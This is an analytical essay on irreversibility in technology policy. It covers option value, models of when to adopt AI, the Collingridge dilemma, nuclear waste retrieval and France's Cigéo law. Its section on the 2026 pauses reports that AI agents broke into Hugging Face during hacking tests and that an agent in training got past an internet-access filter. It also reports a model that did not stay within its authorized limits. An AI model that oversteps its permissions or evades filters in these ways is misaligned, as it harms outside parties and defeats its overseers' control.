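Suppose a government must decide whether to permit a new technology, and only two periods matter. The technology is benign with probability 0.8, in which case it yields 10 in each period of use. If it is harmful, it yields 10 in the first period and causes a loss of 70 in the second if it is still in use. By the end of the first period, everyone will know whether it is benign or harmful, whether or not the government has permitted it.

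- If deployment is irreversible, deploying now is worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (10 − 70) = 4.
- Waiting for one period, and then deploying only if the technology is benign, is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

Waiting is twice as good as deploying now, even though it gives up a certain gain of 10 in the first period. A government that compared deploying now only with never deploying would miss this and go ahead, since 4 is more than 0. The example also illustrates Henry's point. The average yield in the second period is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 70 = −6. A government that treated this average as certain would see no use in waiting, because it would not want the technology in the second period anyway, and it would deploy at once for a total of 10 − 6 = 4.

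Suppose the government can try to withdraw a technology that turns out to be harmful, and that withdrawal succeeds with probability r and, if it succeeds, prevents the whole loss. Deploying now is then worth 4 + 14r, which exceeds 8 when r is greater than 2/7, or about 29 per cent. A modest chance of successful withdrawal therefore justifies deploying now. If the possible loss were 1,000 instead of 70, however, that chance would have to exceed 95 per cent.

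These sums assume that the government knows the probabilities, which is doubtful for a technology that nobody has used. Decision theorists have proposed rules for such cases, two of which appear in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The maximin rule selects the option with the best worst case. The worst case is −60 for deploying now and 0 for both waiting and never deploying, so maximin excludes immediate deployment but ranks a pause and a ban equally. Minimax regret selects the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best result that any option would have given in the same circumstances. The largest shortfall is 60 for deploying now, 20 for never deploying and 10 for waiting. Minimax regret favours a pause over a permanent ban because it counts the benefits that people would forgo.

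### When people can learn only by deploying

The example assumed that the government would learn whether the technology is harmful even without deploying it. If people can learn this only by using the technology, a government that waits will know no more in the second period than in the first. Deploying at that point would have an expected yield of −6, so the government would not deploy, and waiting is worth 0. Deploying now is still worth 4, so it is the better choice even if it is irreversible. The whole 8 that waiting was worth before came from learning whether the technology is harmful before deciding. Economists call this the quasi-option value, the value of learning something while one is still free to act on it.

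For example, a drug trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, and postponing the drug's release for a year will not reveal it either.

Most technologies are between the two extremes. If a period of waiting reveals the truth with probability w, waiting is worth 8w, and the government should compare this with the value of deploying now, 4 + 14r. When deployment is irreversible (r = 0), waiting is better only if w is greater than one half. The right speed therefore depends on how much people can learn without deploying the technology and how well they can withdraw it once deployed.

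Two economic models of AI adoption lead to opposite recommendations largely because they differ on these points. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. In their main model, people learn from the passage of time, because the longer no disaster occurs, the safer the technology probably is. Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt it slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, because there is more to lose. Firms that do not bear all of the damage will adopt too fast. Regulating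 all sectors uniformly helps, but is generally not enough.

Joshua Gans responds to this kind of advice in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, regulators learn about harms from the use of AI. Faster adoption is then generally better because regulators can discover and react to problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger if adoption is reversible. In terms of the two-period example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a high w and a low r, while Gans assumes a low w and possibly a high r.

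Both assumptions are true of some harms. Engineers can test in a laboratory whether a model will help someone write a computer virus, but they can't find out there what ten years of homework help will do to schoolchildren. Gans's argument is still weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, learning about a harm by deploying is useful only if the harm appears while people can still do something about it. Second, having to deploy in order to learn doesn't mean having to deploy widely. If a trial on a tenth of the scale revealed as much as full deployment, with a tenth of the gains and losses, it would be worth 7.6 in the example even if the trial itself were irreversible, which is nearly as good as waiting for knowledge that arrives without any deployment.

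### Losses that differ in kind

All of these calculations put gains and losses on one scale. Sunstein distinguishes option value from the loss of unique things, and only option value fits on such a scale. Option value supports what he calls an "irreversibility premium", an extra sum worth paying to stay flexible. Drawing on environmental ethics, he argues that unique things differ in kind from money and from each other, though he does not mean that they are infinitely valuable. People who mourn the extinction of a tiger species do not value tigers in the way they value a bank balance, and they would find it strange to hear that a friendship or a beach was equivalent to either.

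Sunstein believes that option value fits climate change best, and that the idea of distinctive losses fits the extinction of species. The idea of distinctive losses is a reason for caution about the figure of 70 in the example, which could stand for money that a few good years would earn back or for something that no later gain would replace. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but a reasonable person might decide differently, and the idea does not settle what to do in either.

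Sunstein's remark that every loss is irreversible because time passes also applies to inaction. If a government postpones drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, people permanently lose the chance to use that oil during those years. Whether an act is irreversible also depends on how one describes it. A state can remove a new highway, but it cannot recover the time the highway occupied the land. Irreversibility alone is not a reason for caution. The loss of wisdom teeth is permanent, but no one needs a special principle to protect them. For Sunstein, the change must also be large and for the worse. It is fair to apply the same test to delay. The lost time can never be recovered, but the loss matters only as much as what people would have done with that time.

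### Precautions that no one can undo

A precaution can be irreversible in the more ordinary sense that the money spent on it cannot be recovered. A company that fits a coal-fired power station with carbon capture equipment cannot easily sell it second-hand if climate change turns out to be less harmful than feared. Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, distinguish this sunk cost of policy, which is a reason to act late, from the lasting effects of pollution, which are a reason to act early.

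Economists who modelled the irreversibility of both emissions and investment in abatement found that either could outweigh the other. In a two-period model that Charles Kolstad published in 1996, the outcome depends on how fast greenhouse gases leave the atmosphere and how fast abatement equipment wears out. When he put numbers into a larger model, the result favoured weaker controls. In his model, the irreversibility of emissions matters only if bad news would make people want to take back what they had already released, which would require emissions below zero, and the model doesn't allow that. In the simulations they never wanted this, because they could respond to bad news by emitting less. Alistair and David Ulph (1997) also found cases in which the prospect of learning more about the climate is no reason to pollute less now, contrary to what one would expect from Arrow, Fisher and Henry.

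Pommeret and Prieur challenge this literature's tendency to favour delaying environmental policy. In their model, if a clean-up policy is cheap, society can pollute more now because it can always adopt the policy later. If the policy is expensive, the lasting effects of pollution outweigh the policy's sunk costs, and society should pollute less than it would if everything were reversible. Their calibrated version also gives a lower level of pollution. The disagreement shows that the right choice depends heavily on the figures, and that finding something irreversible on one side of a decision is not enough to settle it.

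Sunstein reaches the same conclusion without a model, and writes of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". For example, cutting emissions may increase reliance on nuclear power, which also has permanent consequences. He still thinks the irreversible losses from climate change justify the irreversible costs of preventing it. He also discusses the judge Richard Posner's proposal to treat modest emissions cuts as buying an option, which would make it cheaper to slow global warming later if it proves severe. Similarly, a country that bans AI research for ten years can repeal the ban quickly, but its researchers may have settled abroad by then.

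### Lives lost by waiting

*Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, estimates how many people could live in the part of the universe that humans might one day settle. Even if all of them had biological bodies, each second of delay in settling it would mean that a hundred trillion possible people never live. Bostrom nevertheless concludes that a utilitarian who gives future lives equal weight should accept a delay of more than ten million years in return for reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would use up less than one per cent of the time available, while extinction would forfeit all of it.

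Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are already alive and reaches a very different result. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, each day of delay might allow many deaths that it would have prevented. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. He rejects the analogy with Russian roulette, because a player who puts down the revolver is safe.

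His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, they would face the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97 per cent. This limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

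The more realistic question is when to launch. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances, and calculates which delay would give people the longest average lifespan. Some of his results follow.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
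| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and safety research is neither very fast nor useless. If it is very fast, people need not wait long, and if it is useless, they gain nothing by waiting. The results depend heavily on how much people care about the distant future. With an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the advice is to launch at once, but to wait 29 years if people discount future years of life by 3 per cent a year.

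The model also overestimates the harm of a short delay. To match an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, whatever their age. But the actual death rate is less than 0.8 per cent a year, based on 170,000 deaths a day in a population of about 8.2 billion. Using that rate in his formula increases the best delay from eight months to about eleven years, for an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year. The true answer would be somewhat lower, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older, but it would still be years.

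In later versions of the model, Bostrom distinguishes the time before anyone can build superintelligence from a pause between building it and putting it to general use. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of these versions, the best choice is therefore to pause for months or a few years at that point, and sometimes to develop faster before it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on researchers being able to study a finished system without its escaping or deceiving them.

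*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-time risk of deploying advanced AI against other dangers to humanity that accumulate while people wait. The best time to deploy is when the proportion by which safety work reduces the deployment risk each year has fallen to the yearly risk from those other dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Much of the gap between a few per cent and 97 per cent is due to whether one asks on behalf of humanity or of the individuals now alive.

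### A delay can end

The best reply to the case against delay is that a society that postpones superintelligence for ten years can still build it in the eleventh, but if a launch causes extinction, no one is left to learn from the mistake. In this respect a pause is easier to reverse than a launch, even if people lose something for good either way.

The reply is correct about humanity as a whole, but the deaths of people who die during a delay remain a loss after it ends. About 170,000 people die each day, so a year's delay would lose about 62 million lives, on the generous assumption that superintelligence would have saved them all. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about 82 million living people on average. Someone who counts only the living should therefore accept a delay of at most about 16 months for each percentage point of risk it removes. The corresponding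 figure in *Astronomical Waste* is ten million years. The dispute over delay is largely about how much weight to give to people who do not exist yet.

An online commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything on a faint chance of immortality. Replying to a different critic, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue for considering only existing people as the correct stance, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it means no one should quote the 97 per cent figure as an acceptable risk.

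Bostrom also worries that people will introduce a brief moratorium and never lift it. He compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. Those in power would usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they would always have reason to leave the launch to their successors. In the two-period example, if a pause has probability b of becoming permanent, waiting is worth 8 × (1 − b), which is worse than immediate deployment when b is more than one half. Bostrom thinks, however, that competition would probably prevent endless postponement unless one country or an international body controlled the technology. People could still lift a ban after fifty years, but that would not help those who had died in the meantime.

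He lists other ways a pause could do lasting damage. Research might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might continue to improve, so progress would be more abrupt when the pause ended. Governments might build a surveillance system to enforce the pause and keep the system afterwards. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully and to prefer a late one to an early one, but they do not make a pause as final as the worst result of a launch.

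Strict precaution is also harder to defend for people who have much to gain from a new technology. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only when, among other conditions, the decision-makers care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum it guarantees. That may be true of a healthy thirty-year-old in a rich country, but it is not true of someone with a fatal illness that superintelligence might cure, because their guaranteed minimum is an early death.

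### Who may accept the price

These calculations estimate how much irreversibility should count, but they do not establish who may accept the risk on behalf of everyone else. In Bostrom's comparison with surgery, the patient decides, whereas a few companies or governments would decide about superintelligence for billions of people whose interests differ. He points out that people who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose and should prefer an earlier launch, while people who are young and comfortable should prefer a later one. He adds that giving priority to the worse off shortens the best delay. Even if an earlier launch would be good for the worse off, that does not show that they have agreed to the risk.

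In the online discussion, a critic objected that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replaces the patient with a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that one can analyse the consequences of a choice separately from who ought to make it. A surgeon can calculate the odds of an operation without claiming a right to perform it. But calculating the best time for superintelligence also requires a discount rate, a weight for future people and a view on which losses money can compensate for. People disagree about all of these, and whoever chooses them has already made part of the decision.

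In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes consent his main demand and complains that Bostrom's paper does not mention it. He concedes that requiring the consent of every person on Earth would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to be a thousand. He cites no survey, and people with a fatal illness might answer differently, but the guess is plausible enough that those who believe the opposite should have to ask people. Binder argues that people who care only about their own survival should be willing to take greater risks than would be rational for humanity, which is another reason not to leave the decision to whoever is in charge.

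Option value supports some procedural duties. The National Environmental Policy Act in the United States requires federal agencies to report any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve, and courts have insisted that they do so before making the commitments. Sunstein explains the law in terms of option value, since officials and the public can keep an option open only if they know they are about to lose it. The law requires agencies only to disclose and consider these commitments, so an agency that has done both may still proceed with the project.

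Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, a Toulouse School of Economics paper, go further and derive limits on the decision-maker. In their model, an activity such as burning fossil fuels brings benefits now but adds to a stock. Once the stock crosses a tipping point, a catastrophe may strike at any time. No one knows whether the tipping point is still ahead or society was past it from the beginning. Each year without a catastrophe is evidence that it is still ahead. If people initially put the chance that they are past it at 50 per cent, and being past it brings a yearly risk of catastrophe of about 10 per cent, ten years without one reduce that chance to about 25 per cent.

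An ideal planner would take this evidence into account and go slowly at first, so that more evidence accumulates before the stock grows large. Real office-holders come and go, and in the model each arrives with the same initial belief and ignores what the quiet years have shown. If this belief is too pessimistic, they do too much too early, because restraint seems pointless to someone who thinks the tipping point has probably already been passed. Guillouet and Martimort show that a constitution can improve on this by temporarily capping early activity, though they prove it only for cases in which the later tipping point is either close or very distant. Independent agencies that preserve evidence from one government to the next would reduce the need for such a blunt rule.

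This result is hard to apply to AI. If office-holders are too confident that the tipping point is still ahead, they hold back more than they should, and the same formula may call for a minimum level of activity instead of a cap. Critics of AI companies mostly fear executives who think there is no serious danger at all, but the model excludes such people because everyone in it agrees that a tipping point exists. The cap is also correct only under the planner's beliefs, which Guillouet and Martimort take as the standard. With a real constitution, there is no such planner, and people disagree about the odds. The model gives a reason to bind office-holders before they decide, but someone must already have the authority to do so.

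## The view that reversibility can be built in instead

Requiring a larger majority and calculating a technology's worth both depend on people being able to settle the main question before the technology spreads. Some writers doubt that anyone knows enough at that stage. They would let a society go ahead in small steps, as long as it watches for mistakes and keeps the means to stop and to repair the damage. A broad mandate then matters less, because no single decision is final.

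### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave this view its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid the harm a technology does, people must know about it while they can still change the technology, which is rarely the case. Croy (1996) repeats Collingridge's example of the motor car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it was easy to change how people designed and used cars, but no one could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today everyone knows about these effects, but "control has become costly and slow". Scholars call this problem the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control.

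Control becomes slow because other technologies and institutions adapt to a new technology, so changing it means changing them too. According to the law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, groups with an interest in keeping the technology also form around it and obstruct attempts to control it.

Collingridge did not think better forecasts would help. He thought people deciding about a new technology cannot even list all the possible outcomes, so they could not begin a calculation like the two-period example. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that no one can justify a decision in advance, and that people should instead look for errors and correct them. He defined a decision as easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake imposes only small costs, which they can remove quickly and cheaply.

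A review of his work by Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, includes several practical criteria for keeping decisions correctable:

- Keep several technical options available, so that society does not rely on one.
- Prefer technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that a wrong choice, once discovered and put right, costs little more than the right choice would have.
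- Prefer technologies with a low control cost, which is the cost of applying a remedy after a mistake. If nobody knows this cost, choose an option with low fixed costs, since a failure then wastes less money.
- Continue to monitor technologies after people have come to depend on them, and involve people whom decision-makers usually leave out.

Collingridge also listed signs that a technology will be hard to change: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure. He found these signs in prefabricated tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

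Suppose a country expects to need another 1,000 megawatts of electricity in ten years. It can order one large power station that takes ten years to build, or 50 small ones at a rate of five a year. If demand stops growing after three years, a country that chose small stations has 15 built and can cancel the other 35, while one that chose the large station has spent three years' money on something that does not yet work. Electricity from the small stations may cost more, and Collingridge accepted that flexibility is generally expensive.

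In large systems, the mistake can also go unnoticed. Collingridge described a "hedging circle", in which planners expect demand for energy to grow and build extra capacity as a precaution. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and demand grows, so the forecast appears correct.

### What flexibility costs

Croy objects that this advice is useless when people need it. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring car exhaust, so nobody could have known which kind of car would be easiest to correct, or how much it was worth paying to make cars easier to correct. People can reasonably expect mistakes, but the mistakes may be too rare or trivial to justify the expense of preparing for them. People may also reasonably choose a less flexible course if a problem is urgent, as with the search for a cure for AIDS.

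Collingridge answered that we can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. He was right about how hard a system will be to stop, since an engineer can see before work begins that a dam will be huge and take ten years to build. But such features are a much poorer guide to the damage that will remain after a system is stopped. Leaded petrol, which did children lasting harm, would have passed most of Collingridge's tests in the 1920s, because the additive was cheap and refiners could blend in as much or as little as they liked.

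Croy more modestly proposes ensuring that some of the alternatives under development are always easy to correct, rather than requiring this of every technology. He also thinks that slow development is justified when people can already predict the dangers. Both suggestions are sensible, but they require the forecasting that Collingridge had hoped to do without.

Politics can also prevent correction. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge saw competition as an obstacle, because rival firms or countries concentrate on improving the same technology and stop exploring alternatives. A few experts can also dominate a field. In the 1930s, the findings of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment, determined a limit for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong.

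Collingridge later wrote that learning by trial and error requires different interest groups to share power, "each having a veto". So he did not see small steps as a way to avoid asking for consent. The veto requirement is stricter than a two-thirds majority, and hold-outs could exploit it even more easily. Genus and Stirling criticise him for not saying who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could influence the decision.

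### Three nuclear programmes

In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, Bergen (2017) treats nuclear power as an experiment in society, because people learn about many of its risks only after building reactors. They may later conclude that the experiment should stop. Bergen therefore calls a technology reversible only if a society can stop developing and deploying it and can undo its undesirable results.

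Stopping is difficult because a technology consists of more than machines. Bergen includes the organisations and rules that run it, and the hopes that people attach to it. In a stable programme these elements reinforce each other. For example, national pride in reactors helps a nuclear agency get money, and the agency builds more reactors, which add to that pride. The programme becomes easier to stop when its elements start to conflict and people outside it have enough information and power to act on the conflict. Such a conflict arises, for example, when safety rules make cheap electricity impossible.

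Bergen applied this framework to India, France and the United States between 1945 and 1980.

India's nuclear programme followed the physicist Homi Bhabha's three-phase plan to move from reactors running on natural uranium to ones running on thorium. The Department of Atomic Energy reported directly to the prime minister, and secrecy kept critics from learning about problems. Nothing seriously disrupted the plan, and Bergen calls the technology largely irreversible.

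France reversed part of its nuclear programme. Its atomic energy commission had designed gas-cooled reactors that were also meant to produce plutonium, and their French origin was a matter of national prestige. The state electricity company, EDF, managed to have reactors judged by the cost of a kilowatt-hour instead. After 1968 France adopted pressurised-water reactors based on an American design. The type of reactor and who was responsible for it changed, but the nuclear programme continued.

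In the United States, one commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate body. Stricter rules raised costs, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, utilities stopped applying to build new plants. In Bergen's view, the country met only the first condition, because it had stopped expanding nuclear power but its existing plants kept running and producing waste that no one could make harmless.

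None of the three countries met both conditions. But Bergen derived the conditions from these same cases, so they illustrate the conditions without testing them. The verdict on India is the least certain, because it may have been possible to stop the programme even though nobody did. The American expansion ended because of rising costs, legal challenges and an accident, not because its planners had prepared a way to reverse it. The cases therefore give little evidence that anyone can build reversibility in from the start.

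Bergen also points out that a technology is useful partly because organisations settle into using it, and the more they do so, the harder it is to remove. If a government might close any reactor at a month's notice, for example, few people would train to run one.

### Waste that people can take out again

In 1969 the United States National Academy of Sciences advised Congress to count the reversibility of a technology as a major benefit and its irreversibility as a major cost. Nuclear waste managers have probably done the most to put this advice into practice. Most countries with high-level waste plan to bury it several hundred metres underground, in rock that should contain it without human supervision. Many people dislike the idea that burial would be final.

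The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011) came out of a four-year project with participants from 15 countries. It defines reversibility as the ability to go back on decisions made while building and filling a repository, and retrievability as the ability to get the waste out again. The agency's "reversibility" is thus closer to what Andrae calls revisability, except that it also requires planners to choose designs that later decision-makers can change without excessive effort. Planners should also set points at which to consider turning back, and agree on the criteria beforehand.

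The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's full report on the project (2011) divides the life of the waste into six stages, each of which makes retrieval harder.

| Stage | Where the waste is | How to get it back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In packages in an interim store | Take the packages out, as the store's design allows |
| 2 | In an open disposal cell underground | Reverse the steps that put it there |
| 3 | In a sealed disposal cell | Prepare the site underground, then open the cell |
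| 4 | In a sealed zone with its galleries filled in | Dig out the galleries again |
| 5 | In a closed repository with sealed shafts | Dig new access from the surface and build facilities to support the work |
| 6 | In decaying packages in the distant future | Mine it |

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency tested this scale with interested groups in several countries. The scale describes partial reversibility well because it shows what people would have to do at each stage, but it describes the effort only in general terms. The agency adds that, based on experience so far, retrieval is likely to cost at least as much as disposal.

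As the waste becomes harder to retrieve, its safety also depends less on people. In the interim store it is safe only as long as someone guards and maintains the building. After closure the rock provides most of the protection, even if the country falls into civil war and forgets that the repository exists. Keeping the galleries open for longer makes retrieval easier but prolongs the dependence on people, so the most reversible arrangement is not the safest in the long run.

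For this reason, the agency rejects retrievability as a substitute for proof of safety. Regulators must be satisfied that a closed repository is safe even if no one ever retrieves anything, so the option of retrieval cannot resolve doubts about whether the rock will hold. This rule counts against relying on reversibility instead of settling hard questions beforehand, and few advocates of reversible technology policy set themselves one as strict.

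The agency also expects retrieval to require the same high-level scrutiny and authorizations as the original burial, since it would expose workers to radiation and the waste would need somewhere else to go. The right to reverse a decision therefore does not guarantee that anyone can do so quickly.

The Asse mine in Germany shows how slow retrieving buried waste can be. Between 1967 and 1978, its operators put about 126,000 containers of low- and intermediate-level waste into the old salt workings. Water later began to seep in. The federal radiation protection office compared the options in 2010 and favoured retrieval, and in 2013 the Bundestag made this the legal aim. The operator has since planned to begin in the 2030s, more than half a century after the last container went in. Asse was not designed for retrieval, so a modern repository should be faster to empty, but no one has yet emptied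 one.

The agency considers geological disposal reversible in principle, since even very old waste could still be mined. Bergen argues that it is not reversible, because in the United States laws and past investment have made it hard to choose anything else, and because burial contains the radioactivity without removing it. If scientists learned to make the waste harmless, burial would have made it harder to reach. Much of the dispute is about whether reversing disposal means undoing the burial, in which case the agency has the better argument, or eliminating the hazard, in which case Bergen does.

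The agency acknowledges that retrievability is also meant to reduce the risk that a repository never goes ahead. That may be a good reason for it, because leaving waste in surface stores indefinitely is dangerous too. But a promise of reversibility can also win consent for a project that will be practically irreversible by the time anyone wants to reverse it. The agency therefore insists that programmes tell the public that flexibility will decrease with time.

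### The French laws on Cigéo

France has written reversibility into law more fully than most countries. Andra, its radioactive waste agency, plans to bury the country's most dangerous waste in a layer of clay about 500 metres below the border between the eastern departments of Meuse and Haute-Marne, in a project called Cigéo.

A planning act of June 2006 made reversible deep disposal the aim of French policy and required the repository to remain reversible for at least a hundred years. Under the act, the government could not authorize construction until parliament had passed a further law on the conditions of reversibility, and only parliament could decide to close the repository permanently.

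Parliament passed the further law in July 2016. It defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages or to reassess earlier choices and change how they manage the waste. Operation must begin with a pilot phase, during which all packages must remain easy to retrieve and Andra must carry out trial retrievals. The government must then present another bill on reversibility before the repository can go into full operation. Reviews must take place at least every five years.

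France combined reversibility with special authorization. Parliament had to define reversibility before construction could begin, will consider it again after the pilot phase, and must pass a law before closure. Each step takes a dedicated act of parliament, although an ordinary majority can pass it. The two safeguards reinforce each other, because working in stages leaves parliament something to decide later, and requiring new laws makes it harder for the operator to move from one stage to the next unnoticed.

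The combination still has limits. The waste will be dangerous for far longer than a hundred years. In 2023 opponents of the project told France's Constitutional Council that the law failed later generations because it did not guarantee reversibility beyond that period. The council agreed that lawmakers must not compromise the ability of future generations to meet their own needs, but upheld the law. A later parliament can also weaken the rules on reversibility.

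In January 2023, Andra applied for permission to build Cigéo. The application needs a technical review, a public inquiry and a government decree before construction can start, and the site holds no waste yet. Cigéo is therefore evidence that a democracy can plan for reversibility over a century, but it will be decades before anyone knows whether the plan works.

### Releasing AI in steps

AI companies have made a similar case for themselves. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". He said that releasing gradually stronger systems gives people time to adapt and legislators time to make rules, with less at stake in each release than in a single leap. He added that the balance of benefits and harms might shift, in which case OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous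 deployment.

OpenAI had tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that generates text. It was worried about misuse, so it first published only a small version, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse by then. The staged release gave researchers nine months to study the model. But OpenAI published the weights at each stage, so although it could cancel later releases, it could not withdraw the versions it had already released.

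A company that keeps the weights and sells access has more control. It can alter or withdraw the service within hours, far quicker than closing a power station. In other respects, advanced AI shows the signs of inflexibility that Collingridge described, since it needs enormous data centres, specialised chips and a great deal of capital. Stepwise release helps only with harms that appear before the next step, and each step may look harmless even if the whole series does not.

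The pace of change makes the dilemma worse. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma to explain why his company, Anthropic, had not pressed for strict rules earlier. He writes that the exact form of the risks was unclear in 2023 and 2024, and that detailed laws would probably have missed the most important ones. Anthropic therefore supported measures that would keep options open, such as laws requiring developers to publish their safety procedures. But he also thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. If so, once the risks are clear enough to write good laws, there may not be enough time left to pass them.

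Amodei now wants compulsory testing by outside experts for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He thinks a government should be able to have a model's release "blocked or reversed" if it is not safe enough, much as aviation authorities do with aircraft. The rules would cover the company he heads, which may find them easier to meet than smaller competitors would. The comparison with aircraft is only partly apt, because grounding an aircraft stops it from doing more harm in the air, but withdrawing a model does not remove malicious software that someone has already written with it.

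The EU's AI Act of 2024 already contains a power of this kind. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first open a dialogue, in which the provider can offer binding commitments. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission could start imposing these fines in August 2026 under the Act's timetable.

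The Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to get it back from professional users, take it out of service or disable it. The Commission's power covers only the European market and is of little use once a model's weights have been published. The Act also does not require AI companies to show before release that a recall would work, whereas Andra must practise retrieving waste before it can fill Cigéo.

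### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the leading developers stopped some of their work. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack had ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

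OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted hacking tests involving outside systems and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

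A second incident occurred on 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI's large run resumed. An agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India (September 2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced that it was pausing all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. Later that month Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

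These events are good evidence that developers can stop, even while racing competitors. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging, because OpenAI found the problem before release, when there was least to undo. Anthropic's Fable 5 returned to service after a suspension in the same year, so withdrawing a model does not have to be permanent.

They are much weaker evidence that developers can undo what has happened. A pause in training does not retrieve anything the agents had read or copied at Hugging Face. The attack also took place during a test, without any public release, so releasing models in steps would not have prevented it. The second incident suggests that OpenAI had not yet learned enough from the first.

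The pauses also did not extend to the whole industry. On 30 September, days after OpenAI announced its second pause, Google presented a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, although it restricted access at first. Bergen's first condition is that a society can stop, and a society does not meet it if one company stops while another continues. Competition also makes each pause more expensive for the company that pauses, as Collingridge would have expected.

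OpenAI says it will resume training when it is confident that it has additional safeguards. It chose this condition itself, after the incidents, and will also decide when it has met it. The Nuclear Energy Agency warns that reversing decisions case by case can look arbitrary and create mistrust, and recommends agreeing on the stopping points and criteria in advance. The French parliament did this for Cigéo before Andra had dug any disposal tunnels.

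## Ecological irreversibility, and what AI could change for good in the physical world

Harm can outlast the activity that caused it. A polluted lake may stay murky for decades after the pollution stops, and the climate will stay warm for centuries after people stop burning coal. Ecologists and climate scientists have studied such cases for longer than anyone has studied irreversible technology, and their distinctions help identify what AI could change permanently in the physical world.

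### Why a lake stays murky

A system shows hysteresis if it changes state at one level of pressure but changes back only at a much lower level. Its state then depends on its history as well as on present conditions.

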